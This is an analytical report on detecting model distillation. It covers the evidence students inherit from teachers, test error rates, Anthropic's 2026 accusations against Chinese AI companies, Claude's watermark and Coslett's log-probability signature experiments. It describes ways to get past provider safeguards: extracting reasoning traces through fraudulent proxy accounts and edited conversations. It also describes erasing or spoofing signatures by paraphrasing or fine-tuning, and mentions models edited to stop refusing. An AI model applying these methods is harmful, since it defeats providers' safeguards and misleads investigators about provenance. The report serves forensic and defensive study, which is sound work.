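# Distillation forensics: can the signs of a copied model be erased or forged?

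## What distillation leaves behind, and two ways to attack the evidence

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some open licences let outsiders do the same. Others do it without permission, and in February 2026 Google and Anthropic both reported a sharp rise in such copying. A student tends to keep measurable traits of its teacher, so an investigator can sometimes use the student's behaviour as evidence of copying. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone can remove or fake those traits.

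### Training on probabilities and training on text

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean observed that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. A network looking at a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between them reflects how the network generalises. A student network that learns to match all of the teacher network's probabilities picks this up. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network's errors fell to 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so it had learned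 a good deal about a digit it had never seen from the teacher's probabilities for other digits.

The standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_S(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_k p_T(k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(k \mid x)}{p_S(k \mid x)}$$

$p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible answer $k$ to the input $x$, and $y$ is the correct answer. The first part rewards the student for getting $y$ right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge; $\lambda$ sets its weight. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture to which the teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit, whereas an ordinary label would give the student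 only "cat".

A language model makes a choice of this kind for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. Distilling one on probabilities therefore means adding up the KL divergence over every position $t$ in texts $y$ that the teacher wrote in reply to prompts $x$:

$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

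This requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step. The teacher's owner has those figures. Unauthorised copiers often have only the outputs, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, points out. They can still use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, here the teacher's own text:

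$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, show how close the two losses are. The full KL divergence at each position can be replaced with an estimate from the one token the teacher wrote, $\log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$, which equals the full divergence on average. The first term does not depend on the student, so it can be dropped from training, leaving the SFT loss.

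Suppose the teacher gives one next word a probability of 0.72 and another 0.20. The student never sees these numbers, but over many samples it meets the first word 72% of the time and the second 20%, and its loss is lowest when its own probabilities match those frequencies. A copier who buys nothing but text is still pulling the student towards the teacher's whole distribution, quirks included. (In a further variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores each token. That takes the teacher's probabilities for somebody else's text, which many paid services do not provide.)

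A signature is any measurable regularity that distinguishes one model's outputs or weights from another's. An inherited signature is the part of the teacher's signature that an investigator can measure in the student. It can appear very early in training. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small student on each of three teachers in turn and could identify the right teacher after 32 examples. Some signatures are deliberate, such as watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider puts into generated text and that may leave traces in students. Most others are accidents of training.

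### Three claims that sound alike

Accusations of copying often combine claims that need different evidence. The most direct claim is that the suspect model, the one whose origin is disputed, contains copied weights, the numbers that training produces. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether they could have come from independent random starting points. Among 210 pairs of open models, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2. But the paper defines a model distilled from another's outputs as independent, so even a perfect test for copied weights would correctly clear it.

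Distillation cases rest on the claim that the suspect model was trained on the teacher's outputs. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the evidence has to come from behaviour or from records of who asked the teacher what. It is easily conflated with modifying the model itself. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) names unauthorised modification and unauthorised distillation as separate infringements, then defines a single verdict that covers both. Even sound proof that the suspect was trained on the teacher's outputs would not show whether the owner had allowed it.

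The remaining claim is that a given text came from a given model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies both this problem and that of tracing a model the investigator can query. Tracing a text is harder because the investigator has less to work with. One of the paper's methods needs only a few hundred tokens of text, but the model's owner must repeat the last stretch of its training on reshuffled data. Another avoids retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens. Showing that a text came from a model would not show that anybody trained on the text. If a suspect model writes like the teacher, that also doesn't prove that its developer queried the teacher. The suspect may have learned from web pages that quote the teacher, or from another of the teacher's students.

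### What the investigator can see

White-box access means seeing a model's weights as well as its outputs, which anyone can do if the developer has published the model for download. Black-box access means seeing only the outputs. Many researchers also use an intermediate category, grey-box access. *EverTracer* (2025) uses this term for access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens, which many commercial services return along with the text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* instead counts output probabilities as black-box, so a "black-box" result may depend on probabilities as well as text.

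White-box methods are more reliable, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because a model's weights are fixed while its outputs vary from run to run. The difference between grey-box and black-box access depends partly on how many queries a tester can afford. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated the next-token probabilities of an open model, OLMo-7B, by sampling the next token repeatedly and counting the results. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of texts was 0.71 with one sample per prompt and 0.92 with sixteen.

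Access to the teacher matters too. Its owner can search the query logs, and the test in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) assumes that the owner has already found in them the questions the suspect model's developer sent.

### Erasure and spoofing

Erasure means removing or hiding an inherited signature while keeping the capability gained. Keeping the capability is the difficult part, because a copier can easily remove the signature by damaging the student but wants a capable model. An erasure experiment therefore has to measure both the signature and the student's ability, and a result that gives only one is hard to use.

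The obvious way to try to erase the evidence is to paraphrase. Chen and Du trained suspect models on reworded versions of the teacher's reasoning traces (the written-out reasoning a model produces before its answer). The evidence weakened when the teacher did the rewording, and weakened further when a different model, Mistral, did it. Their test still flagged every suspect at the 5% level, though the scores had moved into the gap between distilled and innocent models. Recalibrating the test on models that had also learned from paraphrases restored the separation, but investigators would have to guess the erasure method correctly to recalibrate this way.

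Spoofing means giving a model or text the signature of a model it does not come from, called the spoof target. A copier might do it to make a copy appear to come from a teacher whose licence permits distillation, and a rival might do it to fabricate evidence against an innocent developer. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) treats spoofing as a risk in paid AI services, where a seller could pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. A spoofer with a product to sell has to keep the model capable, just as an eraser does, but someone who only wants to plant evidence may not care about capability.

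Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, that a fingerprint should be robust, meaning it survives further training, pruning and merging, and reliable, meaning unrelated models do not match. Erasure attacks robustness, and spoofing attacks reliability. Reliability can also fail without an attacker. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an existing similarity test to Pythia, a family of open research models. The test gave a higher similarity score to two versions trained separately on much the same text (0.798) than to one of those versions and its own fine-tuned descendant (0.771).

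### How often a test is wrong

The true-positive rate of a test is the share of distilled models it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent models it flags. A suspect's p-value is the probability that an innocent model would score at least as high as the suspect did. It is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on how common distillation is.

Chen and Du's procedure shows where such a number comes from. They fine-tuned 50 "shadow" models on a teacher's reasoning traces and another 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions, then scored every model on how well it predicted the teacher's text. The suspect's p-value is its rank among the $M$ innocent shadows:

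$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of innocent shadows scoring at least as high}}{M + 1}$$

With 50 shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, even for a suspect that outscores them all. Single questions were nearly useless, catching fewer than 10% of distilled cases at a 5% false-positive rate, but adding up the same signals over 500 questions separated distilled from non-distilled models perfectly. However, the shadow models shared the suspects' base model and training recipe, which an investigator examining a real company's model will rarely know.

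*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that bounding the false-positive rate requires knowing how the suspect model would score if it had never been trained on the disputed data, and nobody outside the company can train that version. The paper is about claims that a model trained on particular documents, but the same difficulty applies to distillation. It makes an exception for evidence with randomness built in. Suppose a publisher hides a random nine-digit number in an article. A model that never trained on the article has a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking that number first among the billion possibilities, regardless of how else it was trained.

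Failing to compare a suspected copy with unrelated models can lead to a mistaken accusation. In January 2026 the head of the Korean company Sionic AI accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air, because a small set of scaling weights was 96.8% similar in places. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage disclosed its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised within three days of the accusation. Sionic AI then redid the comparison in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and found that an unrelated Microsoft model scored about 0.99 against both Solar and GLM. Subtracting each model's average reduced the correlation between Solar and GLM to about 0.01, while the correlation between GLM and a model that does descend from it stayed near 1.

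Even a measured false-positive rate holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Rawat and colleagues' test detected 13 of 19 distilled students. They then removed the true teacher from the candidates to see how often the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. This happened in none of the 19 cases when the test had been calibrated on other students of the same teacher, and in 5 of 19 when it had not.

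### What a positive or a negative result is worth

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that false alarms are most harmful when most cases are innocent. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 suspect models, 5%, or 500, are distilled. A test with an 80% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 400 distilled models and 95 innocent ones, so a flagged model would have about an 81% chance (400/495) of being distilled. The test would clear 9,505 models, 100 of them distilled, so a cleared model would have about a 1% chance of being distilled.

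| Situation | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Probability of distillation after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test works as designed | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1% |
| Copiers erase the signature | 5% | 1% | 21% | 4.8% |
| Spoofing or chance resemblance | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |

If erasure cuts the true-positive rate to 5%, the test misses 475 of the 500 distilled models. A model that tests negative then still has a 4.8% chance of being distilled, almost the same as before the test, so the result is little evidence of innocence. If spoofing or chance resemblance raises the false-positive rate to 20%, about 1,900 innocent models test positive alongside the 400 distilled ones. A model that tests positive then has only a 17% chance of being distilled, though a negative result remains nearly as informative as before.

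Erasure also makes positive findings less reliable, because true detections become rarer while false alarms stay as common. A stricter test can restore that reliability. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue for judging tests of this kind by how much they catch at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. If the test in the example still caught 5% of copies at a 0.1% false-positive rate, a positive would mean about a 72% chance that the model was copied. A stricter threshold does not help in the same way against a forger who can meet any threshold the investigator sets.

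The starting probability matters as much as the rates. If server logs had already put the probability of distillation at 50%, a positive result from the test with the 20% false-positive rate would raise it to 80%, while a negative result from the test weakened by erasure would lower it from 50% to 49%.

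## What Anthropic's accusations of 2026 rest on

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused Chinese AI companies of unauthorised distillation in February, June and September 2026. Its evidence comes mostly from its own server records, which show who opened the accounts, where the requests came from and what the users asked for. Neither the February post nor the September report describes a test on any accused company's model. The public evidence therefore gives much more detail about who collected Claude's outputs than about what they did with them.

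### The accusations

On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell the access.

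None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

The June accusation was against Alibaba, whose research unit makes the Qwen models. Anthropic made it in a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic attributed around 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day, to operators linked to Alibaba who used about 25,000 fake accounts.

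On September 10, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the list to seven companies, including the three from February, and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
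| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. Alibaba's period also overlaps with the one in the June letter, so its two figures can't be added together. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February count. The increase presumably reflects both growth and better detection, but Anthropic does not separate them. Its September report includes no reply from any of the seven.

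In October, Anthropic described its defences in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which cites "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a count of reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

The main target was Claude's reasoning traces. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives Anthropic's own measurement of how much these traces help train a student model. A student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, against 71.8% for a student trained on summaries of the traces. There is no score for the student before distillation, so the comparison doesn't show how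 much distillation adds overall.

许 describes several defences Anthropic uses against distillation. Preserved thinking stops customers from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, which had been a common way to get Claude to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic first applied it to accounts opened on or after August 31, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse, and now applies it to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks. Anthropic also says it gave up "meaningful revenue", covering trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away.

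The 90 to 99% figure can only cover extraction that Anthropic recognises. It would miss a company that buys transcripts from ordinary customers.

### What the account records can show

The February post attributes each campaign to a company "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings by other AI providers. The specific evidence varies by campaign.

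- DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic says the metadata led to specific researchers at the company.
- The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic also fitted the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

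A shared payment method shows that accounts are linked, but not who controls them. A match with a named employee ties the accounts to a company, though the employee could in principle be acting alone. In MiniMax's case, the volume of use makes that hard to believe, and the switch to a new model within a day looks like an organised project.

Query patterns are better evidence of why someone is using Claude than of who they are. Any customer might send the prompt Anthropic gives as an example, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, look much more like an effort to produce training data. However, a business that runs thousands of documents through Claude also sends near-identical prompts in bulk, so the pattern is strongest as evidence when the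 requested output is mainly useful for training. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to set out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already completed.

Proxy services make it harder to tell which company sent a request. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Every total in the table therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated one client's traffic from another's.

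Outsiders cannot check that work, because the public has Anthropic's conclusions and a description of its methods but not the records behind them. In the same September report, Anthropic lists web domains and a network address for a chain of fake dating apps, so that other firms can look for them, but it lists nothing comparable for the distillation cases. It has said that it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, and there may be good reasons not to show distillers how it caught them.

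### From collecting outputs to training on them

A company can collect millions of outputs and then discard them, or use them in an experiment that never reaches a product. Claims about training need further evidence, and Anthropic has more of it for some companies than for others.

Anthropic's strongest claim is about Alibaba. Alibaba's system added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before the answer, then saved the results and converted them into data for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic says this data helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The instruction and the conversion make it fairly clear that the purpose was to train a model on Claude's output. But Anthropic does not explain how it traced the data to those three releases or say which transcripts were used for each.

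The SenseTime case shows how server logs could come closer to proving that a company trained a model on Claude's outputs. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's logs may record the runs themselves. But Anthropic does not name any resulting SenseTime model. It is more careful about Zhipu, saying only that the company "likely" used the outputs throughout its training process.

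The exchange counts also include many exchanges that no student model would imitate. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. Zhipu used it to grade other models' answers, filter data and clean up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already harvested; in one ten-day period, 770,609 exchanges passed through that cleaning step. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek was using Claude as a reward model, which scores a student's attempts so that the student can learn from the scores. Training on such scores can transfer ability but little of Claude's wording, so a test that looks for Claude's phrasing might miss it.

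Testing the suspect model could fill part of the gap. Tests such as Rawat and colleagues' can attempt to detect whether a model such as Qwen 3.7 behaves like a student of Claude, even when the teacher's text was not marked. A positive result would add strong support to the account records, which already make distillation likely. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the company might have erased the signature, used Claude only as a grader, or never trained on the data.

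Such a test would also have to distinguish Claude from other teachers. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu harvested answers on cybersecurity problems from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. A model trained that way might resemble the other company's model more than Claude, even though Anthropic's logs would contain many requests from Zhipu.

The fact that distillation works also doesn't show that a particular company relied on it. Anthropic says that its own research achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested. That makes the accusation plausible and explains why somebody would run such a campaign, but it doesn't measure how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude.

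### Resold transcripts and rerouted customers

So far we have discussed a company that queries Claude and trains on the replies. Anthropic's September report describes several other routes, which make both the logs and any test on a model harder to interpret.

SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Third-party applications and routing services had recorded their users' conversations and sold them to the vendors. Proxy services do the same, often without telling their users. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to gather training data. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on the absence of Chinese models and the concealed ownership. Anthropic does not describe any transcripts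 reaching MiniMax's training data.

When a company buys transcripts, Anthropic's logs show the original user or the reseller, but not the buyer. A test on the finished model would be most useful here, where the logs are weakest. But the test could not distinguish a company that ran its own fake accounts from one that bought a dataset, since both would have trained on the same sort of text.

Moonshot rerouted requests from its own customers to Claude and displayed the replies as if its Kimi model had written them. Over one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers apparently did not know. One of them, an engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic while believing the model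 was Kimi.

DeepSeek rerouted requests more selectively. It looked for text showing that a customer was using certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent some of those customers' requests to Claude Opus.

This rerouting can mislead anyone who tests a suspect model through its paid service. An investigator who queried Kimi during those ten days might have received an answer from Claude itself, with Claude's signature in it, and could easily have concluded that Kimi was a student of Claude even though Kimi had not produced the answer. With DeepSeek, the result could depend on which software the investigator used to send the questions. Testing downloaded weights avoids the problem, if the developer has published them. Otherwise the investigator would need to repeat the test at different times and through different tools, and treat a sudden change in the results as a sign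 of rerouting.

Rerouting can also spread Claude's outputs to companies that never sought them. Suppose a small developer pays Moonshot for Kimi's answers, with Moonshot's permission to train on them, and some of the answers come from Claude. The developer's model may then test positive for Claude. The test would be right that the model was trained on Claude's text, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the developer set out to copy Claude.

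Xiaomi instead saved conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce new training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's replies to those customers, so an investigator querying MiMo would have been testing MiMo rather than Claude.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text in August 2026, mainly to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. It normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the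 key can check whether the words match the choices the key would produce. The result is more certain for longer texts because they contain more choices to check.

Watermarks could become useful evidence of distillation, since some leave a measurable residue in models trained on marked text. They probably do not help with the accusations already made. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises marking at launch for models released in the EU on or after August 2. Every campaign for which Anthropic has published figures took place before then, so most of the harvested text was probably unmarked.

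By December Anthropic had added the watermark to many older models, including Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which all appear in its distillation cases. Text newly harvested from these models should carry the watermark, with some exceptions. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 and several other older models may not reliably produce it when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Code carries less of the watermark than prose because replacing one term with another often breaks a program, and coding is one of the abilities distillers most want. Completely rewriting the text also removes the watermark.

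Even a clear detection shows only that Claude probably processed the text, whether by writing, translating or heavily editing it. The mark contains nothing about the user, so it cannot show which account produced the text or whether that account was fraudulent. Detection also requires Anthropic's key. For now Anthropic offers a detection service privately to regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers and some others, so an accused company might have to rely on a detector its accuser runs.

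### What a legal claim would need

In its February post, Anthropic accuses the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation that they "violated corporate law", a broader charge than the one Anthropic made in the statement Fortune quotes.

Variant's *License to Distill*, an analysis on an investment firm's website, separates how a distiller obtained the outputs from how it used them in training. The account records are mainly evidence of how the outputs were obtained. For a breach of contract, Anthropic would have to show that the AI company was bound by the terms, broke them and caused some harm. If the breach was the use of banned or fraudulent accounts, the logs might be enough without proof of training. Anthropic also alleges that proxy services used stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, which give programs access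 to a paid service. Those acts could support claims of fraud or unauthorised access if Anthropic could show that the AI company was responsible for what the proxy did.

Copyright is a doubtful basis for a claim about training. American law requires a human author, and a federal appeals court applied that rule to a machine-made image in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Much of what Claude writes may therefore have no copyright. If a person did contribute enough to qualify as an author, it would usually be the customer. Copyright also protects wording but not methods, so a student model that learned to fix bugs as Claude does, without reproducing its text, might not infringe.

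An accused company could also cite a ruling in Anthropic's favour. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use, a permitted use of copyrighted work, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. The ruling separates access from training much as Variant does. The piracy holding would help Anthropic against a distiller only if copyright protected Claude's outputs.

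Congress has taken up the subject too, in a House bill numbered H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act.

Resold transcripts are the hardest case for a contract claim. Variant gives the example of a genuine, paying Claude user who sells their conversations through a browser plug-in. Anthropic might have a claim against that user, depending on its terms, but the company that bought the transcripts may never have agreed to those terms or sent Claude a request. To connect that company with Claude's text, Anthropic would need a record of the sale or evidence from the company's model.

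## Coslett's experiments on erasing and redirecting a log-probability signature

The log-probabilities of a company's model could provide evidence of copying. In *The Geometry of Model Theft* (2026), Anthony Coslett of Fall Risk Research tested whether a copier could remove a teacher's signature from these numbers or replace it with another model's. He cites Anthropic's February accusations as a reason such tests matter. His experiments covered 72 checkpoints (saved states of a model) and 18 training protocols. The attacks he tried during distillation failed, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards removed more of the signature than any of them. He concluded that a copier cannot remove or replace the signature while distilling because "the geometry forbids it", which is a stronger claim than his results support.

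Coslett has a commercial interest in the method. His US provisional patent applications cover the measurement, an authentication protocol that uses it and a scheme for attesting to the results. His later papers list four pending applications in all.

### From log-probabilities to a signature

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Coslett's measurement uses the highest-ranked tokens. If $\ell_{(1)}$ is the highest log-probability, $\ell_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, the gaps between neighbours are

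$$g_k = \ell_{(k)} - \ell_{(k+1)}$$

For probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02, the gaps are 1.28, 1.20 and 1.10.

Coslett's technical note *Gap Invariance* proves that these gaps are the same whether an investigator starts from logits or log-probabilities. The conversion subtracts the same constant from every token's logit, so the constant cancels in the gap between any two tokens. An outsider with log-probabilities from a paid service can therefore calculate the same gaps as someone with the weights. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, multiplies all the gaps by the same factor. At temperature 2, the gaps in the example halve to 0.64, 0.60 and 0.55.

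Coslett checked the proof with Coq, a program for verifying mathematics. The check rules out mistakes in the proof, but it doesn't help with rounding or with services that return only a few tokens. In follow-up experiments, he found that reliable identification needs at least seven ranked log-probabilities. If a company returns fewer, or only text, the test can't reliably identify its model unless the company publishes the weights.

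Log-probabilities also tend to vary between identical requests, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that a simple test on their averages can still detect small changes to a model.

Much of the pattern in the gaps is common to all language models. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a random sample, gives a baseline. For many common distributions, the top values behave like a Poisson point process (points scattered randomly along a line), with average gaps in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The statistic Coslett uses to check for this shared pattern varied by only 1.9% across all his interventions, so it can't distinguish one model from another.

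Coslett therefore works with residuals, the differences between a model's gaps and the baseline. In a simplified example, a model's first three gaps average 1.10, 0.48 and 0.35, and the baseline values are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33, so the residuals are 0.10, −0.02 and 0.02. These residuals form a vector, and the straight-line distance between two models' vectors measures how different their signatures are.

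Convergence is the share of the distance to the teacher that distillation removes:

$$C_T = 1 - \frac{d(S,T)}{d(B,T)}$$

$B$ is the student before distillation, $S$ is the student afterwards and $T$ is the teacher. A convergence of 0 means the student ended as far from the teacher as it began, 1 means their signatures match, and a negative value means the student ended further away. The calculation requires the student's signature from before distillation. This is easy to get in a laboratory, but an outside investigator would need an earlier checkpoint that the company may never have published.

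### Weights that stay and outputs that move

Coslett found that distillation affects two kinds of measurement very differently, and calls this the Two-Layer Identity Hypothesis. The structural layer, a geometric measurement that requires access to the weights, stayed within the threshold for recognising the student as the same model in all 18 protocols. The functional layer, which is the residual vector from the outputs, moved up to 52% of the way to the teacher.

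If this holds generally, only the functional layer is useful for detecting distillation. If a company trained one of Meta's Llama models on Claude's outputs, the structural measurement would still identify the result as a Llama model and would not show any link to Claude. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' tests for copied weights, which treat distilled models as independent.

Coslett calls the structural layer an "immutable anchor", but he later narrowed the claim. *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (2026) describes the layer as stable under "non-destructive" training. In *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (2026), he examined published models whose weights others had edited to stop the models refusing requests. The edits changed the structural measurement by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the acceptance threshold.

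The edits are easy to detect, which helps anyone checking whether a model in service is still the approved version. But because an edited copy no longer matches the original, the test is less helpful to an owner trying to prove that the copy came from their model. The smaller changes might not matter much if unrelated models are hundreds of thresholds apart, since the edited copy would still be far closer to its original than to any other model. That is less likely to hold for a change of 2,300 thresholds.

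### Attempts to erase the signature

For the erasure tests, Coslett assumed a copier with full access to the student's weights. Such a copier can train the student to imitate the teacher's answers and move away from the teacher's signature at the same time. In these experiments, imitation consistently dominated. The signature weakened briefly, then returned within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

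There is a mathematical reason to expect some conflict between matching the teacher and erasing its signature. A student that matches all of the teacher's probabilities exactly has the same gaps, and therefore the same signature, however it was trained.

A student can give the teacher's answers without matching its probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives four candidate words probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Both rank the words in the same order, but the student's log-probability gaps between successive words are 0.88, 0.92 and 0.69, well below the teacher's. A student can therefore give good answers without carrying the teacher's signature. Coslett's experiments show whether training can separate the two in practice, for the attacks he tried.

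The result also depends on how much weight each goal gets in training and on when training stops. A signature that returns within an epoch must have been weaker earlier, and a copier could keep a checkpoint from that point. This would be worthwhile only if the student had already learned enough from the teacher.

Fine-tuning on fresh data removed more of the signature than any adversarial method, but it measurably reduced the student's general capability. Coslett describes the results as a Pareto frontier, where a copier can improve one outcome only by worsening another, and he sees no region of it that favours the copier.

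That last judgement depends on how much capability the copier started with. Suppose distillation raises a student's benchmark score by ten points and the later fine-tuning lowers it by one. The student still scores nine points higher than before distillation, and its signature is weaker. The loss may also vary with the data. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset often makes a model worse at other things, but a large company could use a much broader one.

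Some of the signature may also disappear without any attempt to hide it, because developers often continue training a model after teaching it from example answers. *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* calls the functional layer "volatile" for this reason. In the original paper, Coslett accepts that output tests are time-sensitive and compares them to a tripwire. Outsiders usually first see a model when the company releases it, and by then later training may already have weakened the signature.

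### The apparent spoof

Coslett also tried to make students carry the signature of a spoof target while they learned from a different teacher. The attack seemed to work when the target belonged to a different model family. The student's convergence on the target reached 69.4%, whereas distillation produced 52% convergence on a teacher. The attack failed badly when the target belonged to the same family.

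He concluded that the apparent success was not real. The cross-family target lay only 7.8 degrees from the direction in which distillation was already moving the student, so the student would have approached it anyway.

A simple case shows how large the effect is. Put the student's starting point at the origin and the teacher at a distance of 1. Put the spoof target at a distance of 1 too, in a direction 7.8 degrees away. The student moves 0.7 straight towards the teacher and makes no attempt at spoofing. Its distance from the target is then

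$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 1^2 - 2(0.7)(1)\cos 7.8^\circ} \approx 0.32$$

Its convergence on the target is 68%, almost the same as its true convergence of 70% on the teacher.

If the teacher and the target are equally far away, a student moving straight towards its teacher always converges on the teacher at least as much as on the target. Equal distances therefore can't explain the higher figure for the spoof, but a closer target could. If the target were 0.73 as far away as the teacher, a student that moved 52% of the way to the teacher would show 69.4% convergence on the target. These distances are illustrative, but they show that Coslett's two figures could arise without a successful spoof.

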